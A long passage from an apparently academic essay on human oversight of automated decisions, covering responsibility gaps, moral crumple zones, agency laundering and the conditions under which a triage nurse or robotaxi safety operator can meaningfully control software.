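Like the Therac technicians, Longo's triage operator saw nothing on the screen that looked wrong. But the technicians hadn't formally approved the overdoses, whereas the operator's approval goes on record as a decision, even though it added nothing to the software's decision.

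### How an ineffective overseer makes a bad system acceptable

Besides unfair blame, another argument against these requirements is that having a human overseer can lead the public to accept a system it would otherwise reject.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches depend on people being able to catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that most of the evidence shows they can't.

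People often accept bad recommendations, and they also reject good ones. In London, police officers checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many correct as actually were. American judges have frequently overridden algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The usual remedies are disappointing, because explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

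Green thinks the task itself is partly to blame. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its errors, which can be harder than making the prediction themselves. This is a serious difficulty, but oversight may still help, since even a less accurate nurse may notice things the software has no data on. In one encouraging case Green mentions, child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Most of the discouraging evidence comes from courts, policing and laboratory tasks, so it gives reason to test triage nurses and safety operators but doesn't show how well they catch errors.

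Green's second criticism is that if overseers can't do the job, requiring them gives the public a false sense of security. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court was worried about errors and bias in software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, but it allowed judges to use the scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score if it may never change a sentence, and if it may, a judge's discretion doesn't make it accurate.

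An overseer also gives leaders someone to blame. Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said facial recognition hadn't failed. The companies that made the system also blamed the people using it. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to deploy such an unreliable system.

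Green goes further and says that even effective oversight would make an unjust system easier to defend. That is plausible for mass surveillance, which may be objectionable however accurate it is, but less so for triage software. If nurses reliably catch the software's mistakes, patients are safer and the hospital deserves its better reputation.

### Making the institution prove its case

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, rather than simply removing the human. A government agency would have to justify an algorithm before using it, and the default assumption would be that human oversight doesn't work.

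The agency would first have to publish a case for the algorithm, showing that its use shouldn't be banned outright, that the decision suits an algorithm, and that the algorithm is accurate and fair enough for the stakes. If the agency planned to rely on human overseers, it would also need evidence that they could do the job and that decisions would improve. Green suggests running laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use the system, and then monitoring how often staff override it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure, which requires city departments to get the council's permission before they use surveillance technology.

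A public hospital that wanted to use triage software would have to show that its nurses made better decisions with the software than without it. It could give nurses realistic cases, some with the wrong triage category on the screen, and count how many errors they caught. If they caught almost none, the hospital couldn't cite their approval as a reason to trust the software.

Green's proposal would let an algorithm make most decisions alone when they need little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy. Green warns that too much human involvement could make these decisions worse. However, under the proposal, people may die while an agency gathers evidence for a system that would have saved them. The proposal is also designed for governments, so a private hospital or a robotaxi company would need a regulator to do the council's job.

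### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that the human "takes the fall" may mean that the blame is misplaced, that the institution loses its incentive to fix the system, or that the institution wrongs the operator. Any of these can be true without the others.

Showing that blame is misplaced requires comparing what the operator knew and controlled with the blame they received, and doing the same for managers and designers. Elish does this in detail for Three Mile Island and Flight 447. These cases illustrate the pattern but can't show how common it is. That would require a sample of accidents chosen without regard to who was blamed. The sample would also need to include accidents with no human in the loop, to check whether the blame has anything to do with the requirement.

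The best evidence for the claim about incentives would compare how quickly organisations repair known faults when they have an operator to blame and when they don't. Elish's own cases offer the claim little support, because blaming the operators in public didn't prevent changes. After Three Mile Island, the presidential commission recommended paying more attention to how people and control systems interact. AP reports that the loss of Flight 447 led to new rules on airspeed sensors and pilot training.

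However, both accidents were famous disasters with large official investigations. When a single patient dies in a waiting room, a hospital that disciplines the nurse may well investigate no further. Having a human in the loop may also affect what institutions do before anything goes wrong. AP found that Airbus had known of problems with the sensors since at least 2002, but the pilots' presence may not have caused the delay in addressing them.

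Whether the institution wrongs the operator is partly a moral question, but it also depends on whether managers knew that the task was impossible and whether they told the staff. Contracts, training materials and internal warnings could show this. If a hospital knows that its nurses can't check the software's categories but makes them sign anyway, it wrongs them even if no patient is hurt, because it exposes them to blame they can't avoid. A well-paid safety operator who took the job after an honest account of the risks has a weaker complaint. Operators may also suffer distress from doing such work, which is a harm even if nobody blames them.

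In Detroit, the detective deserved some of the blame, but the chief could still use that blame to defend the technology. Conversely, a hospital might fix its software within a week but unfairly dismiss the nurse who approved the software's mistake.

### How far the replies succeed

One reply is that some operators are at fault. Police said the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash had been streaming a television show. Longo borrows a distinction between operators who were overloaded or not competent to do what was asked, operators who knowingly broke a sound rule, and operators who reasonably disagreed with the rule. An investigator using this distinction would normally blame only those who knowingly broke a sound rule.

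The reply shows that blaming an operator isn't always scapegoating. Elish already accepts this, since she says the operators at Three Mile Island made real errors. But it doesn't show that anyone else is innocent. One person's blame doesn't reduce another's, so a manager who ignored a warning is no less negligent because the operator was watching television. An operator can also make an error without being at fault, which is roughly how the Paris court saw the pilots.

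Another reply is that people take more care when they know they can be blamed, so holding the operator responsible may save lives. This is reasonable when more care would help. A nurse who fears an investigation may look up from the screen and see that a patient is grey and sweating. More care wouldn't help Longo's operator, because studying the confidence score wouldn't reveal that the sensor had misread the casualty. Green also cites research in which automation weakened operators' sense of control and responsibility, so making them responsible in a job description may not change how they behave.

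Fear of blame can also make people careful in the wrong way. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime is more likely to face criticism than one who detains someone harmless, which may partly explain why judges override recommendations to release. A triage nurse could likewise protect themselves by over-triaging every doubtful patient. If the threat of blame does make people careful, it should also work on managers, who can often prevent far more errors than a nurse can. The reply therefore justifies holding operators responsible for what they can check, but it doesn't justify holding only operators responsible.

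The best reply is that misplaced blame calls for fairer rules, not for removing the human. Longo suggests that interfaces show how uncertain a category is and that logs record the reasons available to the operator at the time. An employer could promise not to discipline staff for errors they could not have detected. The Paris ruling shows that a court can assign blame beyond the last person to touch the controls, although the maximum fine, €225,000 per company, is unlikely to change much by itself.

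This argument succeeds against anyone who wants to remove the operator only to end unfair blame, and removing the operator might not even do that. Other drivers often rear-ended Google's early self-driving cars, and Google blamed the human drivers in its public accident record. Elish suggests that the cars may have contributed by driving in ways people didn't expect. If so, the blame fell on members of the public who had never agreed to take part in the system.

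Fairer rules are less effective against Green's objection, because a hospital can treat its operators fairly and still use their approval to make bad software look safe. A hospital that promises not to blame operators for errors they can't detect also has to work out which errors they can detect. If they can detect almost none, it should give them better information or stop describing their approval as a safeguard.

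## The case for leaving tragic choices to machines

Better information can help a nurse recognise a heart attack, but it may not settle which of two patients a doctor should give the last ventilator. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that people should sometimes leave such choices to machines and accept that nobody is responsible for the outcome. He thinks some of these responsibility gaps are worth having, while most philosophers who write about them want to close them or deny that they exist.

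His main examples are ventilator triage early in the Covid-19 pandemic and a car that can't avoid a crash and must either kill its passengers or hit people outside.

### What makes a choice tragic

Suppose a doctor can save an 80-year-old patient or a 50-year-old, but not both. Normally the doctor would have a duty to save each of them. Danaher calls a choice tragic if it involves a conflict between duties or values that no decision can resolve. The duty the doctor fails to meet still applies, so even the best choice leaves a moral "taint".

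Danaher takes this idea from the philosophers Bernard Williams and Lisa Tessman, who defended it against two kinds of sceptic. Some say that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. The doctor can't save both patients, so saving only one breaks no duty. Others say that one duty outweighs the other once the facts are known. The doctor could, for example, estimate how many years of healthy life each patient would gain and save the one who would gain more.

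Williams's answer relies on a difference between beliefs and desires. Someone who thinks they married on a Friday, and then learns it was a Saturday, drops the first belief. But someone who wants to spend the summer both in Aruba and on a fellowship in New York may choose Aruba and still regret missing New York. Williams thought moral conflicts were like conflicts of desire. The doctor who saves one patient still feels the obligation to the other, and this unmet obligation is the moral remainder.

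Regret alone doesn't prove that the obligation was real, since people can feel guilty about not doing things they had no duty to do. Tessman offers two deeper reasons to think it was. Values such as freedom, equality and health don't seem to be measurable on a single scale, so a gain in one can't cancel a loss in another. People are also unique, so saving one patient doesn't fulfill a duty to a different one.

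Danaher knows that many readers will reject both reasons. He replies that it may be enough if choices seem tragic, or if people can't be sure that they aren't, because a doctor who is unsure will still worry about having chosen wrongly. This is plausible as a point about distress, but it supports only part of his case. If calculating healthy years was the right method, a doctor who ignored it made a mistake, and it might be fair to hold them responsible. Danaher's later claim that nobody should have to answer for the outcome of a tragic choice therefore depends on the choice really being tragic.

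### Three ways of coping

According to Danaher, people cope with tragic choices in three ways. One, which he calls illusionism, is to persuade themselves that there was no real conflict. A doctor might decide, for example, that the patient's score settled the matter. This keeps people cheerful and able to work, since a doctor who dwelt on every past patient might hesitate over the next one. But they have to suppress the truth, and repeated reminders of the conflict may break the illusion and leave them feeling like hypocrites.

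The second way is delegation. Danaher borrows an example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority, in which two farmers agree to divide a field fairly but disagree about what is fair. They let an arbitrator decide and follow the ruling instead of their own reasoning. Similarly, many American states recommended committees to make triage decisions for doctors. But a human delegate may suffer in turn. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatic material so that other users don't have to. People who delegate too often may also lose the ability to make moral decisions for themselves.

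The third is to make the choice and accept responsibility for it, which Danaher calls responsibilisation. Many people admire this most because it is honest and develops a person's moral agency. Danaher worries that other people then blame the decision-maker for not resolving the dilemma as they would have. He also cites Elish's moral crumple zones to warn that rushing to find someone responsible can produce a scapegoat.

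### What a machine changes

Danaher's central argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Delegating a tragic choice can spare a person guilt and blame.
2. If the delegate is human, some of the guilt and blame passes to the delegate.
3. Present-day machines don't feel guilt, and it makes no sense to blame them.
4. Delegating to a machine can therefore spare one person without burdening another, provided that nobody traces responsibility for the outcome back to a human.

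Danaher welcomes a responsibility gap because of the condition in the last step. If software allocates the ventilators but the hospital names a doctor as responsible for each allocation, or a law requires the doctor's approval, the doctor has the burden back. Danaher is mainly interested in responsibility before the decision. He thinks that once people accept that choosing is no longer the doctor's job, they no longer have grounds to blame the doctor for the choice.

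A driver in an unavoidable crash has too little time to weigh anyone's claims, but may still feel responsible afterwards. In *The Argument for Not Closing Accountability Gaps* (2022), a review of Danaher's article for Jotwell, Rebecca Crootof recalls an argument against putting steering wheels in fully autonomous cars. After a fatal crash, the person at the wheel would blame themselves for not intervening, even if no human could have reacted in time. In such a crash, the wheel adds guilt and saves nobody. (Crootof admires Danaher's article but expects to go on arguing for closing accountability gaps.)

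Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices where people are confident that the system is reliable and takes account of the competing moral claims. Even then, people who hand over too many hard choices may let their moral agency weaken. Danaher leaves each society to find its own balance between this risk and the benefits of delegation. The argument would fail for a future machine that could suffer from making the choice.

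The restriction to tragic choices excludes less than it seems to, because Danaher also thinks such choices are everywhere, particularly in public decisions about scarce resources. In a crowded emergency department, moving one patient up the queue makes another wait, so almost every triage decision might qualify. But the triage nurse's main task is to work out who is dangerously ill, and software can get that wrong. Even when allocating ventilators, someone may need to check that the blood results belong to the right patient before the software ranks anyone. Danaher's argument supports delegating the choice that remains once the facts are right, but it doesn't justify failing to check them.

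### Drawing lots instead

One objection to leaving tragic choices to machines is that a lottery might spare people those choices more easily. Danaher takes this objection from Ronen Perry and Tal Zarsky's work on lotteries in law. Suppose three sailors are on a life raft that will sink under their combined weight, and two can survive if the third goes overboard. Drawing lots is quick and doesn't require anyone to judge whose life is worth more.

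Danaher agrees that institutions should often use lotteries, and adds that computers can help run large ones. But he thinks many tragic choices should be based on reasons rather than chance. Someone dividing a budget between hospitals has to consider many unequal needs, and machine learning can find patterns in more data than a person could take in.

The objection succeeds when two patients have equal claims. A hospital can draw lots in front of witnesses, whereas families might suspect complicated software of favouring someone. Danaher's reply works better when claims are unequal. If one patient has a 90% chance of surviving on the ventilator and another has 10%, an equal lottery ignores a difference that most people think matters. The hospital could give the first patient more tickets, but somebody would have to decide how many. Somebody would also have to decide how software should weigh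 survival against age or time spent waiting.

### Whether the delegator stays responsible

Ezio Di Nucci, whose argument Danaher discusses, holds that delegating a choice never reduces the delegator's responsibility for the result. In an example Danaher adapts from Di Nucci, hospital managers who must divide money between treatments for different illnesses let a machine do it. They would have been responsible for the result if they had divided the money themselves, and Di Nucci sees no reason why choosing a different method should excuse them.

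Danaher accepts that the managers are responsible for deciding to delegate, but gives three reasons why they may not be responsible for everything that follows. First, there is some moral distance between delegating the choice and the choice itself, as there is between the farmers' decision to use an arbitrator and the arbitrator's ruling. Second, recognizing how tragic the choice was should make people less inclined to blame the managers for delegating it. Finally, he thinks perhaps nobody should have been responsible for the outcome even if a human had chosen.

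An arbitrator is a person who can explain the ruling and take the blame for a bad one, so the comparison with the arbitrator shows how responsibility can pass to somebody else. It doesn't show that responsibility can disappear, which is what Danaher's argument requires.

Danaher's third reason is better, but it makes the machine seem unnecessary. If it is unfair to hold anyone responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice, people could stop blaming doctors. Danaher answers that the habit of blame is deeply rooted, and that machines could be "the disruptive force we need to break this link". They might be, but people could equally blame whoever bought the machine.

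Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, takes the criticism of blame much further, arguing that the whole system of holding people responsible is flawed and often harmful, and that AI doesn't threaten the benefits people hope to get from that system. On this view, the case for less blame doesn't depend on a choice being tragic or a machine being involved. Gogoshin does not think people who do grave, malicious harm should get away with it, but holds that society can pursue justice without retribution, and sometimes without punishment.

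Di Nucci and Danaher may each be right about different outcomes. If the software consistently ranks disabled patients last, the managers should answer for that, because they could have found the pattern by testing. If it chooses between two patients with almost equal claims, and either choice would have been defensible, there is little reason to hold the managers responsible for which one died.

### Delegation as an excuse

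A hospital might also delegate a choice in order to avoid explaining it. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) describes a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject. The chair appoints a committee of people known to oppose the subject, then tells angry colleagues that the committee decided. Rubel, Castro and Pham call this agency laundering, by analogy with mixing illegal cash into the revenue of an honest business.

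By their definition, a hospital launders its agency if it meets five conditions. It is morally responsible for some area, such as allocating ventilators. It gives software a causal role in that area and presents the software as having some morally relevant quality, such as neutrality. Doing both obscures the hospital's own part in the results, so it fails to properly account for something it is responsible for. The main wrong is that families can't demand the hospital's real reasons.

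Delegation isn't always laundering. In a variation on the example, the chair appoints the committee out of a sincere commitment to democratic decisions, though the chair expects it to abolish the subject. The chair then owes colleagues an explanation only for appointing the committee. A hospital that publishes its reasons for using software and the software's known weaknesses could be in a similar position.

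In reply to an earlier version of this argument, Danaher says that if nobody ought to take responsibility for a tragic choice, the hospital has nothing of value to launder. This assumes that the choice really is tragic, which a dishonest hospital would also claim. Even a real dilemma at the bedside may result from an earlier decision that was not a dilemma. For example, the managers may have had the money and a clear warning, and still bought too few ventilators. Similarly, a crash may be unavoidable only because the car was going too fast in fog.

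Danaher also replies, more practically, that institutions should establish openly, before they delegate a choice, that it is tragic and that the benefits of delegating outweigh the loss of human agency. He adds that if the delegation causes serious unexpected harm, a social insurance fund could compensate the victims without making any individual liable. The open inquiry would answer much of the objection, but only because the managers would have to account for their decision, leaving no gap in responsibility for the policy.

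Keeping a human in the loop doesn't rule out laundering either. Rubel and colleagues point out that an institution can launder its agency through people as well as machines, for example by giving a human too little time to prevent a car accident. But they think requiring human judgement can help if the human must give independent reasons. They read *State v. Loomis* this way, since it required judges to support their sentences with factors other than the software's score. The defendant then gets a person's reasons for the sentence, even if Green is right that the requirement doesn't make the decision more accurate.

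### Writing the trade-off down

A doctor can reach a decision without working out how much weight each consideration had. Programmers may have to specify the weights, which could make tragic choices harder to ignore and so increase the burden on the software's designers. Danaher takes this objection from the debate about COMPAS, the risk software in the *Loomis* case. That debate showed that some attractive standards of fairness can't all be met at once.

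Suppose software predicts which patients would die even with a ventilator, and the hospital refuses ventilators to those patients. In group A, 50 of 100 patients would die even with a ventilator, and in group B, 20 of 100 would. In both groups, the software identifies 80% of the patients who would die, and 80% of its predictions of death are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who would die even with a ventilator | 50 | 20 |
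| Patients the software predicts will die | 50 | 20 |
| Correct predictions of death | 40 | 16 |
| Patients wrongly refused a ventilator | 10 of the 50 who would have lived | 4 of the 80 who would have lived |

The software is equally accurate for both groups by two reasonable standards. Yet 20% of patients in group A who could have survived are refused a ventilator, compared with 5% in the other group. The designers could equalise those rates only by giving up equality on at least one of the other standards. Danaher reports that some defenders of algorithms welcome the need to choose because it exposes compromises that human decision-makers had kept hidden.

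Danaher concedes that software can have this effect, but says designers can avoid it by building a system that combines many considerations without revealing how it weighs them. Some machine-learning systems already work like this, and he thinks their opacity may be an advantage for tragic choices.

This is Danaher's weakest reply, because it conflicts with his own condition that people should delegate only when they are confident that the system deals properly with the competing claims. They could test an opaque system on a thousand imaginary patients, but they would then have to decide which results were acceptable, and so would face the trade-offs again. If they don't test it, they won't know whether they are wrongly refusing group A four times as often. The hospital would then seem to be engaging in illusionism, which Danaher himself considers the least attractive way of coping. Rubel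 and colleagues would add that designing a system expressly to avoid accountability is laundering agency in advance.

### Sparing people from wrongdoing

Danaher's argument is largely about suffering and unfair blame. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) argue in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* that being responsible for wrongdoing makes a person's life go worse, which is a reason to automate decisions even if the human decision-maker would never suffer.

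Some of the harm of being responsible for wrongdoing comes from consequences such as punishment, lost friendships and guilt. But Mainz and colleagues, following the philosopher Victor Tadros, claim that this responsibility is also bad in itself. In their example, a parent's daughter, Anna, and another person, Dora, are in hospital after a fight. One attacked the other, who acted in self-defence, and nobody will ever find out who the attacker was. The parent would still hope, for Anna's sake, that it wasn't her. Mainz and colleagues think this hope would make sense even if both had died and no further consequences could affect Anna.

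They apply this to a government deciding whether officials or an AI system should assess applications for financial aid. Both would make the same number and kinds of errors, so applicants would fare equally well with either. But if officials do the assessing, some of them will become responsible for wronging people. The government therefore has a reason to prefer the AI, though other reasons could outweigh it. The argument assumes that responsibility gaps exist and that a government can create one deliberately.

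Mainz and colleagues distinguish their view from Danaher's by describing two racist recruiters who reject Black applicants, one because he enjoys it and the other out of habit. Neither faces a dilemma or feels any distress, so Danaher's argument gives no reason to replace them with software for the recruiters' own sake. Mainz and colleagues think both men's lives would go better if they stopped doing wrong, whether or not the men realise it.

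Consider a triage officer who allocates ventilators for a region and feels no guilt about anyone who dies. Suppose first that the officer gives disabled patients low priority out of prejudice. Like the recruiters, the officer is doing wrong, and handing the decisions to software would prevent that. But protecting the patients is much more important, and replacing the officer with a fairer person would also protect them.

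Suppose instead that the officer applies a fair rule carefully and still has to refuse someone. The patient's claim goes unmet, but it is hard to say that the officer has done wrong. If they haven't, software can't spare them any wrongdoing. This argument is therefore weakest in tragic choices that a conscientious person makes well, which is where Danaher's should be strongest. A follower of Tessman could reply that the officer breaks a duty whichever patient they choose. But breaking a duty unavoidably isn't the kind of wrong that the recruiters commit, and it is much less obvious that it makes the officer's life worse.

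The lack of guilt may still matter, but automation wouldn't restore the officer's moral sensitivity and could remove an occasion for exercising it.

Mainz and colleagues also consider the objection that automation takes away the chance to do right. For the sake of argument, they give each right decision a value of +10 for the person responsible and each wrong one −10. If people decide correctly only 4 times in 10, the average value per decision is (0.4 × 10) − (0.6 × 10) = −2. A machine's decision scores higher, at 0, because nobody is responsible for it.

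Few hospitals would keep an officer who was wrong 6 times in 10. If the officer is right 95% of the time, the same calculation gives (0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 10) = +9, which strongly favors the human. The result would reverse only if being responsible for a wrong decision were more than 19 times as bad as being responsible for a right one is good.

Mainz and colleagues think that wrong decisions can count for more than right ones. They compare processing two job applications correctly with processing four, where three go right and one ends in a racist rejection. If each right decision counts as +10 and the wrong one as −10, both situations total +20, but most people would rather be in the first. This preference may reflect concern for the rejected applicant more than for the decision-maker, though, so it doesn't show how much wrongdoing harms the wrongdoer.

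Doctors might also find it paternalistic if a hospital replaced them for their own good. Mainz and colleagues answer that their argument gives only one reason among many, which could strengthen an existing case for automating a decision, such as one based on speed or accuracy. In triage, that reason could at most decide between a human and a machine that were equally good for patients.

### Who inherits the choice

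Suppose 40 doctors in a region each decide a few times a year who gets a ventilator. The region then asks ten people to write an allocation rule, and software applies it, so the choice moves from the doctors to those ten. Their burden could be lighter than the doctors' was, since they have time to deliberate, share the decision and never meet the patients. It could also be heavier for each of them, because every death under the rule is partly their doing. Nurses and doctors still have to disconnect patients and tell families the result, so some of the distress may stay with them.

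Crashes are different because a driver who swerves on instinct hasn't chosen a policy about whom to kill, while an engineer who decides that the car should protect its passengers first has months to think about it. Automation may therefore create a deliberate tragic choice that nobody faced before. Replacing a written rule with a system that learns from data changes less than it seems to, because someone still decides what counts as a good outcome. Susienka makes this point about loan software, which a bank may design to avoid bad loans even if it turns away some reliable borrowers. Public opinion doesn't settle the matter either. Susienka cites John Harris's argument that a preference for killing one person over another doesn't become moral because millions share it.

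The patient who didn't get the ventilator still has an unmet claim. If Williams is right that the obligation remains after the choice is made, it should also remain when a machine makes the choice. Sparing the doctor from guilt doesn't give the family an explanation or an apology.

Da Silva (2024), in *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps*, offers a way to decide how much of this someone should take on. Da Silva denies that every gap needs filling and proposes six conditions for when one does:

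- The gap arises where there is a threat of more than trivial harm.
- Nobody can avoid the gap, or there are good reasons to allow it.
- Someone can do something about the harm.
- Doing so would serve a purpose of holding people responsible, such as blame, compensation or apology.
- There are reasons to call on a particular person to do it.
- Nothing else would serve the same purpose.

These conditions lead to different conclusions about different parts of the ventilator case. An insurance fund can compensate the family, so no individual has to. If the hospital dealt with a real dilemma honestly, there may be nobody to blame. The hospital's director could fill part of the gap by apologising and explaining, which a fund can't do, without taking the blame for the death.

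## The case for requiring effective control, not mere presence

A nurse who has ten minutes with each patient can catch errors that a nurse with thirty seconds will miss, though both are "in the loop". Some philosophers and engineers therefore think the debate should be about what the human needs in order to be useful. On their view, a hospital should count a nurse's approval as a safeguard only if the nurse has the means to control the outcome.

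### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments supported the principle without a detailed account of what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) aimed to define it precisely enough to guide engineers. They argue that being in the loop is not enough, because a soldier who presses a button whenever a light goes on takes part in an attack but may know nothing about the target and have no other option.

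Their definition adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose agoraphobia keeps them indoors while a stranger needs help outside can see the reason to help but can't respond to it. Someone who acts after brainwashing may respond to reasons, but the process isn't theirs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the process through which people act, and set two conditions for it.

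The first is tracking. The system's behaviour must change when the relevant human reasons change, or when the facts that bear on them do. They give the example of software that seems to tell wolves from huskies perfectly but is actually looking for snow, because most of the wolf photographs it learned from had snow in the background. It would call a husky in the snow a wolf. Triage software could go wrong in the same way. If patients who come by ambulance are usually sicker, the software might learn to give a low priority to anyone who walks in. It would often be right, but it would fail a man who walked in with a heart attack, because it would be tracking how people travelled and not how ill they were.

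The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where a driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes but is responsible because they chose to drink earlier. Similarly, a pilot should check before a flight that the cockpit will let them do their duty. If the pilot reasonably relied on engineers who were careless, responsibility traces back to the engineers.

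Tracing requires more than naming someone. Kozlovski (2025) notes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash would also have needed suitable training and a system that made it feasible to act.

Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that software could be under meaningful human control while faithfully carrying out a manager's prejudice against disabled patients. The conditions also help little with tragic choices. Kozlovski points out that reasons sometimes don't favor any single option, which leaves it unclear what a system that tracks them should do. If two patients have equally strong claims to the last ventilator, somebody still has to decide how to break the tie.

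### Four conditions for the overseer

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole system, including its designers and the laws around it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, concentrate on the overseer. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power.** The overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option".
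- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. If watching a fleet of automated vehicles is so dull that anyone's mind would wander, the overseer lacks self-control in this sense.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

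Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions are enough for moral responsibility. An overseer who changes a university's admission rankings out of racism is therefore responsible for the result, but isn't an effective overseer.

A nurse who wants to protect patients is effective exactly when they are responsible. A hospital that blames such a nurse for a death must therefore accept that the nurse had the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent it. It can't also say that no nurse could have checked the software properly in the time available.

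The definition is less useful for deciding whether a particular nurse meets it. Sterz and colleagues say that effectiveness comes in degrees, and they leave open how much is enough. Epistemic access means knowing enough to achieve the aims of oversight, so a hospital may have to count the errors its nurses catch to tell whether they have that access.

The conditions do help identify what might go wrong. If nurses must file a report each time they override the software, they may accept a category they doubt. If they see the software's category before they examine the patient, they may notice mainly the signs that agree with it. Asking them to assess the patient first could reduce this effect, although it takes longer. Sterz and colleagues also use the conditions to find omissions in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers a system's output but doesn't mention its input. A nurse who doesn't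 know that the software never receives a patient's skin colour may not realise that they need to look for a grey face themselves.

### How much the human can change

Chiodo and colleagues add a test of causal power by sorting arrangements according to whether a person's answers can change the result. In their example of route-planning software, a driver who can only accept or reject one route is a trivial monitor, and a driver who picks from several performs an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the driver says they want to visit their sibling, the software asks when they are travelling and what they need to bring, and each answer affects what it asks next. It may eventually suggest taking the train or travelling on another day.

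Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction where possible, because it allows more human judgement and reveals more of how the system reached its result. They warn that it also makes responsibility harder to assign. If a nurse answers twelve questions from the software and the patient later dies, an investigator could rerun the case with the fourth answer changed, but the software might then ask questions that the nurse never answered. Chiodo and colleagues think this trade-off between explaining a result and assigning responsibility for it is unavoidable.

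They also sort failures into five categories: the machine, the workflow, the interface between human and machine, the human, and outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws. The categories come partly from ethics consultations with more than 25 AI start-ups, where developers often dismissed a problem as "human error" and so not theirs to solve. They make a useful checklist but don't show how common each failure is.

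The Uber crash involved several kinds of failure. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds, which was a machine failure. It warned the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact, which was a workflow failure. The operator had been looking down, which was a human failure, and the car's interior made it possible to watch a video.

Chiodo and colleagues class this operator as a trivial monitor because the operator could take over but couldn't otherwise influence the car's decisions. That seems to understate the operator's formal power, since someone who takes the wheel can swerve as well as stop. But people can have more formal power than they use in practice. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, people could act on the software's score as they chose, yet according to Chiodo and colleagues, the courts treated those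 people as if they were only monitoring the software.

### The nurse and the safety operator

Suppose a triage nurse sees each patient and the software's proposed category, and has thirty seconds to choose any of five categories. Suppose also that a safety operator sits in a robotaxi that almost always drives well. The table applies all three accounts to both cases.

| Condition | Nurse with thirty seconds | Safety operator |
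|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Partly met: the category can reflect what the nurse notices, if there is time to notice it | Partly met: the car responds to ordinary traffic, but perhaps not to situations its designers didn't foresee |
| Tracing | Doubtful for the nurse, though a clinical director who has tested the software could meet it | Doubtful for the operator, though an engineer or manager could meet it |
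| Causal power | Met | Met with several seconds' warning, but not with a fraction of a second |
| Epistemic access | Weak: a glance at the patient and no time for questions | Weak: the operator sees the road but not what the car has failed to recognise |
| Self-control | Mostly met, but less so late in a long shift | Weak after hours in which nothing happens |
| Fitting intentions | Usually met, unless managers reward speed | Usually met, unless boredom leads to carelessness |
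| Chiodo and colleagues' class | Endpoint action, or trivial monitoring if the nurse can only accept or reject | Trivial monitoring |

Neither overseer meets every condition, but the nurse's position is easier to improve. The nurse mainly lacks information, which more time would provide. The operator struggles to be ready at the right moment. Sterz and colleagues count a reflex, such as slamming on a stop button, as a controlled decision, so an alert operator could be effective even in a split second. But giving the operator more time in which nothing happens would not make them alert.

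The hospital may be able to give the nurse more time per patient without hiring anyone. Sterz and colleagues suggest that software could select the cases that most need review. At thirty seconds each, 100 patients take 50 minutes. If the software refers only the 20 cases where its confidence is lowest, the nurse can spend two and a half minutes on each in the same 50 minutes. But nobody checks the other 80, so any error the software makes with high confidence goes uncorrected.

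### Twelve flawed assumptions

In its 2025 paper on human oversight, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes twelve common assumptions that it considers flawed. The two about the technology are that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers planned for, and that it will hand control to a person when something unusual happens. A system may fail to detect that a case is unusual, so an overseer who waits for an alert may never get one.

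Seven more assumptions each imply that the overseer meets one of Sterz and colleagues' conditions. Institutions assume causal power when they assume that overseers have the authority and suitable tools to override a system. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or even banned overrides.

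Institutions take for granted that overseers have the knowledge they need when they assume that automation doesn't influence human judgement, that overseers know when to step in, and that explanations improve oversight. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients, and they chose less accurately when the software gave a wrong recommendation with an easily understood explanation.

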